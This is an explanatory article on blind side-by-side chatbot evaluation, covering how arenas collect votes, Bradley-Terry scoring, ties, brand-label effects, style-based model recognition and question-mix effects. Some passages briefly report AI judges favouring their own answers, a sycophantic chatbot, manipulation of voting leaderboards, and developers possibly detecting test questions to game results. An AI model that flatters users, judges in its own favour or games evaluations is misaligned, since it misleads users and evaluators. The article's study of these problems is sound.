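# Blind side-by-side evaluation of chatbot answers: separating user preference from answer quality

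## What does a blind side-by-side comparison of chatbot answers record?

In a blind side-by-side comparison, people read two or more chatbot answers to the same question, without knowing which system wrote which, and say which one they prefer. AI companies run these tests to choose between versions of a model and to train new ones. Public websites use the votes to rank chatbots, and companies cite the results in papers and advertisements. The method is appealing partly because it needs no answer key, so it also works for requests with no single right answer, such as a poem or a piece of advice.

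A parent might type, "Why do leaves turn red in autumn? My daughter is six." Two answers appear side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. According to answer A, which is three sentences long, many trees make a red pigment in autumn while their green chlorophyll breaks down. According to answer B, the red was there all summer, like a painting under a green blanket, and in autumn the blanket slips off. Below the answers are four buttons: "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The names of the two models appear only after the parent votes by pressing "B is better".

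Answer B is wrong because most red leaves make their red pigment in autumn. The blanket story holds for yellow and orange leaves, whose pigments are in the leaf all summer. The parent's choice is still reasonable. They may not have known the botany, which would explain why they asked, or they may have known it and thought a six-year-old would remember the blanket and could learn the chemistry later. The website records one vote for B in either case.

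Preference is which answer a person chooses, for whatever reason. Answer quality is how correct, complete and useful an answer is for the question, judged by a standard independent of the vote. For the leaf question, that standard might be a botanist's marking sheet. Answer A would beat answer B on correctness, but the botanist might well rate B as more useful to a six-year-old, so the parts of quality can also conflict.

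A vote measures preference directly. Whether it also measures quality is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmark papers and found that only 53% offered any evidence that the test measured what its makers claimed.

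*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that go back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Measures of the same thing should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less well with measures of something else (discriminant validity). If votes measured quality, a ranking built from votes should match one built from expert marking, and it should not follow, for example, the amount of bold type in the answers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French government's comparison site Compar:IA, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) state that rankings built from votes measure human preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy.

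### How Arena collects its votes

Public websites where visitors put questions to two unnamed models and vote on the answers are generally known as arenas. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began as a student project at UC Berkeley, opened in April 2023, and now belongs to a company called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original procedure. The platform selects the two models. Visitors write their own questions, which gives them a reason to use the free service and gives the researchers a wide range of questions. A visitor who can't decide after one exchange can keep chatting with both models until they prefer one, so a vote sometimes covers a whole conversation.

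The instruction on Arena's *How It Works* page is to decide "which answer best fits your needs". It doesn't include checking facts, and the parent in the example followed it correctly.

Arena shows the models' names immediately after each vote. According to its *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't affect the rankings, and neither do votes from Side by Side mode, where visitors pick the two models themselves. After each vote, Arena draws a new pair of models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Under the sampling rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, but new and leading models appear more often. Arena reweights the votes to compensate and waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model.

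Since 12 May 2026 the rankings have also included votes from some visitors who came to talk to a single model. Arena turns a tenth of those sessions into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes come with longer and harder questions, and that the company discards comparisons where the visitor skips the vote, so every vote it keeps names A or B. The company also found that these voters leaned towards the answer on the left, and it added a correction. Arena's votes are therefore no longer all collected under the same conditions, though voters still choose between two unnamed answers.

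In January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. On 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes across 427 models (Arena, 2026). In June 2026 the company's chief executive reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations for the whole platform, which also covers images, video, code and search, with over 10 million visitors a month (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Many of the conversations were in modes that have no voting, but voting is also optional, so the votes come only from people who chose to cast one.

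### From votes to a score

A ranking needs one score per system, but most pairs among 427 models are rarely or never compared directly. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It uses decisive votes, those in which the user picks a winner.

Give each system a positive number for its strength: *a* for system A, *b* for system B. The model assumes that A's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

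P(A wins) = a / (a + b)

B's chance is b / (a + b). Divide one by the other and the sum cancels, which leaves the odds of A winning:

odds = P(A wins) / P(B wins) = a / b

Now take the natural logarithm of both sides:

log-odds = ln a − ln b

The model defines a system's score as the logarithm of its strength, so the gap between two scores is the log-odds that the higher-scoring system beats the other. Using the model then requires only finding the scores and choosing units for them.

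A computer finds the scores by searching for the values that make the votes people cast most probable. With two systems, the search is easy to do by hand. Suppose A wins 70 of 100 decisive votes, and let p be A's chance of winning a single vote. The probability of one particular run of 70 wins and 30 losses is p⁷⁰ × (1 − p)³⁰, which peaks at p = 0.7, A's win rate. With hundreds of systems, the same search becomes a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the data layout in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each vote has a row and each model has a column, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and zeros elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won, and the fitted coefficients are the scores.

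The units come from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one by convention. One unit of log-odds therefore equals 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7 points. For the 70% win rate, the odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85, and the gap is about 147 points.

| Share of decisive votes | Odds | Log-odds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 1.04 | 0.04 | 7 |
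| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 147 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 | 241 |
| 90.9% | 10.00 | 2.30 | 400 |

Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 1,000 to every score changes no prediction, so whoever computes the scores has to choose a reference point. Chatbot Arena gave one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a fixed score of 1,114 (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). Zilinskas and colleagues set the average model to 1,000. A score of 1,200 from one site therefore can't be compared with a score of 1,200 from another.

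The scoring model can predict votes for pairs of systems that have never been compared. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds multiply (2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44) and A should beat C in about 84% of votes. This prediction assumes that all systems sit on a single scale from weak to strong. But voters might prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its detail and C to A for its tone, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that when such cycles are common, forcing the votes into one score per model can give unstable or distorted rankings.

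Models far apart in rank can still be close to evenly matched. On 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up, which gave it a predicted 51% chance of winning a comparison between the two. Against the model in fifteenth place, which had 1,493 points, its predicted chance was 55%. Arena adjusts these scores for length and formatting, so the percentages apply to answers that match on both. To keep readers from making too much of small gaps, Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, showing the best and worst ranks the model could hold given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores.

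### What the score leaves out

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and lists what each record contains: the two models, the button the voter pressed, a scrambled identifier for the voter, the time, the language, the number of turns, the lengths of the question and answers, and some labels for the type of question. The log doesn't record the reason for a vote, so a vote from someone who caught an error looks the same as one from someone who liked the bullet points.

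The comparison also doesn't record how much better one answer is than the other. A score gap reflects how consistently people choose one side, though it is easily mistaken for the size of the difference in quality. Suppose two systems give equally sound answers, but one always opens with empty praise that nearly everyone finds irritating. If 95% of voters pick the other, the gap is over 500 points. Now suppose one of two medical answers contains a dangerous dose, and only a few voters notice. The safer answer might win 55% of the votes and lead by only 35 points, even though a dangerous dose is a more serious fault than empty praise.

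The scores also don't show whether either answer was any good. Chen and colleagues use a simple model in which the voter perceives some level of quality in each answer and has a minimum acceptable level. If both answers fall below it, the voter presses "both are bad". Otherwise, the voter picks the better answer or calls a tie. The "both are bad" button therefore records an absolute judgment, while the A and B buttons record a relative one. In their data, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties, so more than a third of all votes named no winner.

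The classic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. An analyst can drop them, count each as half a win for each side, or use an extended model with a separate term for ties. This choice can change the measured lead considerably. If 100 votes split into 49 for A, 21 for B and 30 ties, dropping the ties gives A 70% of the wins and a lead of 147 points. Counting them as half-wins gives A 64% and a lead of 100 points. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports the same effect in real Chatbot Arena votes. For one of the closer pairs of models, a study needs 186 judgments for a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it drops ties, and 300 if it counts them as half-votes.

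In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used three Arena datasets to test whether a tie means that two models are about equally strong, and found little support for the idea. How close the two models' ratings were had almost no bearing on how often voters called a draw. The question mattered more. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, as graded by a language model. If the parent had asked for the capital of France, both models would have said Paris, and Arena would have learned almost nothing about either from a tie.

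Relative and absolute judgments can also diverge over time. Chen and colleagues found that, for pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month during 2024. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so the scores alone would not have shown this shift.

### Choosing, rating, and choosing among five

Instead of comparing two answers, people can rate each one separately, from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings can show that both answers are poor, or that one is far better than the other, but people use scales differently. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise voting because they saw no way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) raises the same problem even for the thumbs-up, which can mean "excellent" from one person and "fine"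 from another.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, shows how differently annotators can use a five-point scale. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one annotator used the extreme scores 1 and 5 for 10% of items while another used them for 81%. When annotators compared items in pairs, their rankings were modestly closer to the group's consensus, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for separate ratings. These results may not carry over to chatbot answers, because judging whether a picture is beautiful is a different task from judging whether an explanation is true.

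Better agreement doesn't show which format measures quality better, because people may be agreeing about something else. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored chatbot answers from 1 to 7, in one condition seeing a single answer at a time and in the other seeing two together. Across 500 comparisons, the two sets of scores ranked the answers differently 58% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be pairs that tied under one format and not the other. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different features when they see two answers together, which would mean that the format partly determines what they judge.

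Findings conflict on whether rating or comparing takes less effort. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* describes ratings as potentially cheaper and easier to give, but comparisons as better for ranking a few good contenders. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which had people judge computer-generated gestures, comparing pairs was about six seconds faster per page than rating. That result may not apply to chatbot answers, because a gesture takes moments to watch, while a user comparing answers has two long texts to read before giving one verdict.

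In a strict forced choice, the voter must name a winner. Arena's four buttons don't require this, but its newer votes from converted chats come close, since only verdicts for A or B are kept. A forced choice produces more decisive votes from the same number of people, but it also produces a winner when the voter sees no difference or thinks both answers are terrible.

Some studies show five answers at once, which changes what the percentages mean. Five equally strong systems should each win a fifth of the votes, compared with half when there are only two. In the extended Bradley–Terry model, a system's chance of coming first is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. A system that would beat each of four equal rivals 70% of the time in separate pairs should therefore take about 37% of the five-way votes.

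The extension assumes that adding an answer takes votes from the others in proportion to their strength. This assumption fails when some answers are similar. Suppose 60% of voters want a short answer, and two of the five systems give nearly identical short ones, so each gets about 30% of the vote. A long answer that suits the other 40% comes first, although it would lose 60 to 40 against either short answer alone. Length is also a problem. Chatbot Arena's answers averaged 269 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data up to January 2024, so a set of five would run to about a thousand words, and some voters will skim.

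A vote for the best of five answers ranks the winner above each of the other four but leaves the six pairs among those four unordered. A full ranking would cover all ten pairs but take more work for the voter.

### Four things a designer has to settle

Whoever sets up a blind comparison decides what to hide, what to ask, who votes and what outcome to record. Arena and Compar:IA both hide the models' names until the user votes, but this doesn't hide a recognisable writing style. In 19% of the decisive Compar:IA votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, users had picked the two models themselves, so they knew which models they were comparing but not which one had written each answer.

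The query set is the set of questions that the systems have to answer. On Arena, visitors ask their own questions. A company or research team may instead write its own list, which can favor a particular system, whether or not this is intended. The voters may be any visitors who choose to take part, as on Arena, or they may be paid annotators or specialists in the subject. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models.

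A comparison usually records a preference, but a study can also ask whether people would read an answer to the end, share it or come back for more. These are engagement outcomes, and they are only stated intentions when people report what they would do. A study can also record what people actually do. Arena has moved partly in that direction with its leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. The leaderboard, opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files a model produced and how often they make it try again.

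## Does hiding the system's name make the comparison blind?

Hiding the names stops voters from judging an answer by the company behind it, unless they recognise the writing style. How much this matters depends on how far a name shifts people's judgments and how often voters can work out the name. Researchers have measured the effect of labels on judgments several times, though mostly with "human" and "AI" rather than the names of rival chatbots. Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary voters can work out which chatbot wrote an answer.

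### How a label changes people's judgments

A label effect is the change in how people judge a text caused by naming its source. Researchers usually measure it by showing the same text to two randomly chosen groups and naming the source for only one.

Of these experiments, the one in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) is most like an arena. The researchers took 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "Is the earth flat?" and "What started WWII?". For each question, they paired a human answer with one from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. They then had 846 people choose between the answers in up to five pairs each. The 445 people who didn't see the sources chose the human answer 29% of the time, and the 401 who did see them chose it 33% of the time.

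Naming the sources cut the AI answers' lead from 153 points to 124 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The paper's subtitle, *Until They Know It's AI*, overstates this effect, because the AI answers still won two-thirds of the choices. But a 29-point drop would matter on a leaderboard like Arena's, where only 34 points separated the top fifteen models. The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other and the paper's significance test groups the data by gender instead of by person.

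Researchers at the Wharton School ran a similar experiment with ethical advice, described in the school's publication Knowledge at Wharton. They took dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a newspaper column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and gave GPT-4 a sample of his writing so that its answers would sound like his. They divided nearly 650 people into three groups. The first group read only the dilemma and said whether they would rather have advice from a human or a computer, and 72% did not prefer the computer. The second group read Appiah's and GPT-4's answers with the sources named, and 53% did not prefer the AI's. The third group read the answers blind, and 46% did not prefer the AI's.

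The label effect is the seven-point gap between the last two groups. If the groups were equal in size and each person gave one verdict, the margin of error on that gap would be about nine points, so it could be chance. The 19-point drop between the first two groups is harder to attribute to chance. Much of the reluctance to take advice from a machine seems to fade once people see the advice, although the first group was answering a different question.

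Medical messages show a similar pattern. Digital Health Insights' *Patients prefer AI-written messages … until they learn "who" wrote them* (2025) summarises two studies. In the Stanford study, people rated AI answers to 59 clinical questions an average of 3.96 out of 5, against 3.05 for the clinicians' answers, which were about a sixth as long. In the Duke study, 1,455 people mildly preferred AI-drafted messages but were slightly less satisfied when they learned that AI was involved.

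Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) ran the most carefully sampled test, in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. In mid-2024 a random sample of 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income. For about half, the article ended with a line attributing it to ChatGPT. These readers rated the article's accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in learning more about the policy, but no less likely to support it. The effect on accuracy ratings was smaller among readers who had first seen a short explanation of generative AI, so it may have weakened since 2024 as more people have started using the technology.

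Labeling a chatbot as AI has little effect on people who already know they are talking to an AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A plain AI label made no detectable difference. A label disclosing the flattery lowered people's trust in the system's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.15. Labels may therefore matter mainly when they add information people didn't already have.

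Brand names would have some effect of their own in a comparison between two chatbots, but none of these experiments swapped one chatbot's name for another's, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if Arena showed the names before the vote. A small average effect could also hide large effects on individuals. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes earlier research in which disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings slightly but made them vary much more, because some readers became very critical and others didn't care. Brand names could divide voters even more, since a company's name would sway its fans and opponents in opposite directions.

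### How a label changes an AI judge's verdict

Many studies replace human voters with AI judges, which are language models that score or rank answers. Like people, these judges trust the same text more when it is labeled as coming from a human, according to research cited in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026). Researchers have also tested the effect of brand names on AI judges.

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post on ten topics. Each model then picked the best post on each topic with the model names hidden, shown correctly or shown falsely. Gemini picked its own posts 45% of the time with no names, 11% when they carried the name Gemini and 51% when they carried the name Claude. Claude picked its own posts 47% of the time with no names,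 60% under its own name and 18% under Gemini's.

The judges' ratings for coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved much less, by at most 12 points out of 100. That is plausible, because a small shift in rating can reverse the order of two closely rated posts. With only ten topics and three judges, the exact percentages don't mean much, but swings of 30 or 40 points on unchanged text are hard to dismiss.

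These results could reflect each brand's reputation, a judge's preference for its own work, or both. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated the second by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", with no brand names. To remove the effect of writing style as well, they had the judges score sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a shared list of 200 sentences. Across ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "another" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. When the team repeated the test with research proposals, the overall score rose by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, but the feasibility score fell slightly.

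Without labels, the judges in this experiment showed no reliable preference for their own selections. Chae and colleagues adjusted this result for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), models favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each model ranked all eight answers without names. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. The researchers repeated the test with names showing for 200 of the questions, and the advantage on those questions fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15.

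One likely reason for the difference is that these judges read full answers, which contain a model's writing habits, while the judges in the story experiment read sentences that no model had written. This can happen without a judge recognising its own answer, because the same model may apply the same standard for a good answer when it writes and when it ranks.

Ansari and colleagues' result also doesn't rule out the brand effect that Saraf and colleagues found. Ansari and colleagues measured the gap between how a model ranks its own answer and how the other judges rank it. If the name "Claude" moved Claude's answers up one place with every judge, that gap wouldn't change.

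### Can people recognise a system from its writing?

The simplest giveaway is an answer that names its own model. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Chatbot Arena filters out votes where this happens. Other clues are harder to filter. A system may often use certain emoji or a particular opening phrase, or format its citations in a way no other system does. Once voters learn the pattern, they can recognize the system in later comparisons.

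Different companies' chatbots also have recognisable writing styles. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked AI models to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces and to explain their reasoning. The models' explanations linked Claude to quiet endings and spaces around dashes, GPT to hedged claims and a missing comma before the last item in a list, and Gemini to stacked adjectives and a mixture of straight and curly quotation marks.

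Software can use such patterns to identify systems very accurately. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on the output of five well-known chatbots and several families of open models. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tried to identify three leading models from their answers to Arena users' questions. The tasks differ in difficulty, so each accuracy figure should be compared with the accuracy of guessing.

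| Study | Task | Guessing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Which of five chatbots wrote this? | 20% | 97.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | Which of four sizes of one model wrote this? | 25% | 59.8% |
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* | Did a given model write this? | 50% | Over 95% for most models |
| Cho and Kim | Which of two answers is from a given model? | 50% | 91% to 100% |
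| Desai and colleagues | Which lab's model wrote this? (no list of options) | Near zero | 98% or more for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (best three AI detectors); at most 35% for other labs |

Removing the formatting helps only a little. When Sun and colleagues told four open models to answer in plain text, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. With a limit of 100 words, it was 93.0%. The remaining word choices were enough to identify most answers.

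Versions of the same model are harder to tell apart. Claude Fable 5.2, the best detector in Desai and colleagues' study, named the right lab almost every time for the three biggest companies, but it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Hiding the names therefore probably conceals identity better in a test between two versions of one company's assistant than in a test between two companies' assistants. The detectors were general-purpose models with no special training for the task, so an AI judge may be able to recognise the big labs' work even when the names are hidden.

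A classifier's accuracy is weak evidence of how well ordinary voters can recognise a system, because voters don't study thousands of labelled answers first. The closest evidence on people is mixed and comes from a different task, telling human writing from AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people couldn't reliably separate news written by six language models from news written by people. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and users of mental health services had some difficulty telling therapists' answers from AI answers, but did well above chance.

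Regular Arena voters may be better than most people at recognising models, because they see the names right after each vote and can learn how each model writes. Even a wrong guess can bias a vote. For example, someone who likes Claude may vote for a Gemini answer because they think Claude wrote it.

Researchers could measure recognition directly by showing a separate group of people the same pairs of answers, telling them which two systems were involved and asking which system wrote each answer. A separate group is better because voters asked after voting may attribute the answer they preferred to the system they like, and asking them before voting would make them think about the brands. If 60% of the guesses are right, and people who don't recognise the writing guess at random, then about 20% recognised it and half of the other 80% guessed correctly by chance.

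Even that much recognition could affect a close ranking. Suppose two models would tie if nobody knew their names, and naming them would raise A's win rate to 58%. If a fifth of voters recognise the models, A wins 51.6% of the votes in the supposedly blind test. That is a lead of 11 rating points, more than the gap between the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard. A published study by Otus Web claims to have removed brand bias, but such a claim would need the support of a recognition test of this kind.

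### Who else knows which system is which?

"Blind" usually describes only the voters, but other people in a study can also influence the result if they know which system is which.

The person who chooses the questions can favor one system. If they know that one assistant is strong on recipes and another on tax law, their mix of questions can decide which one wins. Someone who doesn't know which systems are in the study can write or sample the questions instead, and fix the list before any system answers. On Arena, visitors write their first question before they see any answers, so they can't tailor it to the pair of systems they get. But they can write follow-up questions after reading both answers, when they may suspect which systems wrote them.

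Whoever collects the answers decides whether to switch on web search, whether to retry after an error, and whether to trim a long list of links. Written rules make it harder to give one system a second chance that another doesn't get. Immediately replacing the names with random letters keeps the next person from knowing which system wrote each answer.

The analyst has to decide what to do with ties, incomplete responses and people who voted suspiciously fast. These decisions can affect the result more than the brand names do. In the earlier example, dropping the ties instead of counting them as half-wins added 47 points to the lead. An analyst who knows that the sponsor's product is ahead has a reason to drop them. Analysts can avoid this temptation by choosing how to handle these cases while the systems are still called A, B and C.

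Developers are the hardest group to blind. A company that can tell test questions from ordinary traffic could answer them with a better model or use more computing power on them. Researchers can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts and keeping the questions secret until they have all the answers. A public arena can't hide the test from the developers who supply the models, and some of these developers also test private versions there before release.

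### Doesn't everyone use chatbots by name?

Outside a study, nearly everyone knows which chatbot they are using. A blind vote may therefore be a poor guide to which one people will choose.

The most widely used chatbot is not always the one users rate highest. BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users* describes a study by the British company Prolific in which ChatGPT came eighth, behind versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, although it dominated the market. ChatGPT was the first AI system many people had talked to, and its name had become shorthand for AI. Such a head start can keep a product popular even when people prefer a rival's answers.

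People can also become attached to a product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* partly attributed this to a general dislike of changes to familiar products. An anonymous X user then built a website where people could compare the two models blind. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*, the early results people posted were split. Some of the anger may therefore have been about losing something familiar rather than getting worse answers. But people chose whether to post their results, and a few isolated answers can't reproduce months of conversation with the same model.

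Sometimes the name is a good reason to choose a product. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* quotes a graduate student who used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to keep her information from the US government. When she wanted to complain about her university, she trusted ChatGPT more, because the Chinese government wouldn't find out what she had written. She might well have preferred the other system's answer in a blind test both times, but her choices would still have made sense.

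Whether to show the names depends on what the study is for. If a company wants to claim that people prefer its answers, it should hide the names, because otherwise the result may reflect what people think of the brand. If it wants to predict which assistant people will use, it should show participants each assistant's name, price and privacy policy.

In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students on a digital circuits course compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They knew which system was which and picked the pairs themselves, because the researchers wanted to capture the influence of brand recognition. The study had no blind group, so the votes alone can't show how much of a preference came from the brand and how much from the answers.

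A study can answer both questions by randomly assigning people to see the same answers with or without names. If an assistant wins 60% of the blind votes and 50% of the named ones, people prefer its answers when the names are hidden, and showing the names lowers its share by ten percentage points. A third group could see the names swapped, as in the experiment with AI judges, provided the researchers tell participants about the deception afterwards. Detecting a small label effect takes many votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 29% to 33%, as in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, a study would need about 2,600 independent choices in each group.

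## How far do the results depend on the questions, the voters and the date?

Suppose a chatbot wins 70% of the votes on questions that ask for a definition, such as "What is inflation?", but only 40% on questions that ask for analysis, such as "Should I fix my mortgage rate now or wait?" Its overall win rate depends on how many questions of each kind the study contains.

| Definitions | Analysis | Overall win rate | Lead in points |
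|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 64% | +100 |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | +35 |
| 33% | 67% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 46% | −28 |

The chatbot leads whenever more than a third of the questions ask for definitions. The answers and the voters' tastes are the same in every row, so two careful studies, one of homework questions and one of financial planning, could end with opposite winners. Readers can work out the result for their own mix of questions if a study gives a win rate for each kind, but not from the overall figure alone.

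Scale AI, a company that sells training data, runs a chat app with models from many developers and ranks the models by its users' votes. For *SEAL Showdown* (2025), the company used a language model to sort the users' prompts into 14 types of task, 13 topics and five levels of difficulty, from questions most people could answer after primary school to mathematics olympiad problems. Most prompts fell in the three easier levels, and only 12.4% were about coding.

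The company then compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, which makes a model work through a problem before answering. The thinking versions did better on hard prompts, but hard prompts were too rare to give them a consistent advantage overall. In the scores Scale AI had not adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, Claude Opus 4.1 shared second place with its thinking version. The two models might have ranked far apart on a site where most people asked hard questions.

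The mix of questions can also change within one leaderboard. Arena's newer votes from converted chats involve longer and harder questions, so a model that handles those well could gain points without having improved.

### Where the questions come from

Researchers who write their own questions can include some with known answers, which lets them check whether answers are correct as well as count votes. They can also have many voters judge the answers to each question and see where people disagree. MT-bench, an early chatbot test, has 80 questions that its designers wrote to separate strong models from weak ones, and experts judged the answers.

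The drawback is that the voters didn't ask these questions and may not care about the answers. Someone without a mortgage can say whether mortgage advice sounds helpful, but they won't have to act on it. A short list is also a small sample of questions. Even if 2,000 people judge answers to the same ten questions, a different ten could easily produce a different winner. Publishing the whole list at least lets readers check whether the questions favour one system, which they can't do when they see only one query, as in the Otus Web study.

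Voters who write their own questions usually know what they need the answer for. The parent who asked about red leaves knew the explanation was for a six-year-old. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may be unable to check what they are told. Some voters test chatbots on subjects they know well, which lets them check the answers but makes their questions less like everyday ones.

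Voters' own questions can also miss whole areas of a system's behaviour. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study by the research company Prolific in which 23,404 people in the UK and US chatted with pairs of unnamed models about topics of their choice. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, 10.5% for personal advice and only 2.4% for technical help. Afterwards, people compared the models overall and on four specific qualities. They declared a tie in only 10% of the overall comparisons but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may not have given voters enough evidence to judge, as when the topic was football.

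A third option is to sample real users' questions from a product's logs. This gives the right mix of questions for that product, though another product's users may ask about other things. The main drawback is that the people judging the answers don't know the context. If the logged question is "Is this normal at her age?", they have to guess what the user was worried about and which answer would have helped.

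Scale AI avoids this by asking the person who wrote the message. Its app occasionally offers users a choice between two answers during a conversation, one from the model they were already using and one from a rival, with both names hidden. The conversation then continues from the answer they prefer. These voters want the answer and know the context, although they may still be unable to check it. They can decline the comparison only before they see either answer, so they can't skip a pair because they dislike the answers, but they may skip when they are in a hurry or the subject is private.

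In this design, the model in use has often written the earlier part of the conversation, so its next answer may fit better. Scale AI includes a term for this possible advantage in its scoring model.

Researchers can also fix the topics in advance, for example by collecting 50 questions each on health, law and cooking, so that every topic has enough votes for a separate result. People rarely ask about each topic equally often, so the overall figure needs reweighting to match real use. Topic is also a poor guide to difficulty. "What is a tort?" and "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" are both legal questions, but the second is harder because the answer depends on where the person lives and what the lease says.

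### What happened when Microsoft suggested the searches

The best experiment on this problem involved search engines. In 2012 Microsoft began advertising that people preferred Bing's results to Google's by nearly two to one in blind tests. In the study behind the claim, described in CBS News' *Freakonomics challenges Bing's success*, nearly 1,000 people each ran ten searches of their own and chose between the two sets of results, with branding and advertisements removed. Of these people, 57.4% chose Bing more often, 30.2% chose Google more often, and 12.4% had no overall favorite.

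These are percentages of people, not searches, which can make a small lead look large. Suppose everyone has a 55% chance of preferring Bing on each search. After ten searches, about 50% of people will have chosen Bing more often and 26% Google, with the rest split evenly. That is also a lead of nearly two to one.

Microsoft then worried that people who had to invent searches might not search as they normally do. Its second study, reported in *bing your brain test then test again* (2013), therefore used about 500 queries from Google's list of the top searches of 2012. Participants saw five at a time and picked one, or asked for another five. This time 52% of people preferred Bing and 36% preferred Google, which reduced Bing's lead from 27 percentage points to 16. The second study also used different people at a later date, so the new queries may not fully explain the smaller lead.

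The public could take a similar test at BingItOn.com, which Microsoft launched as a "fun, non-scientific online test". Visitors ran five searches, and the site suggested terms they could use. For *A Randomized Experiment Assessing the Accuracy of Microsoft's "Bing It On" Challenge*, Ayres, Atiq and colleagues (2013) sent about 1,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to the site and randomly assigned each person to use Microsoft's suggestions, popular search terms or terms of their own.

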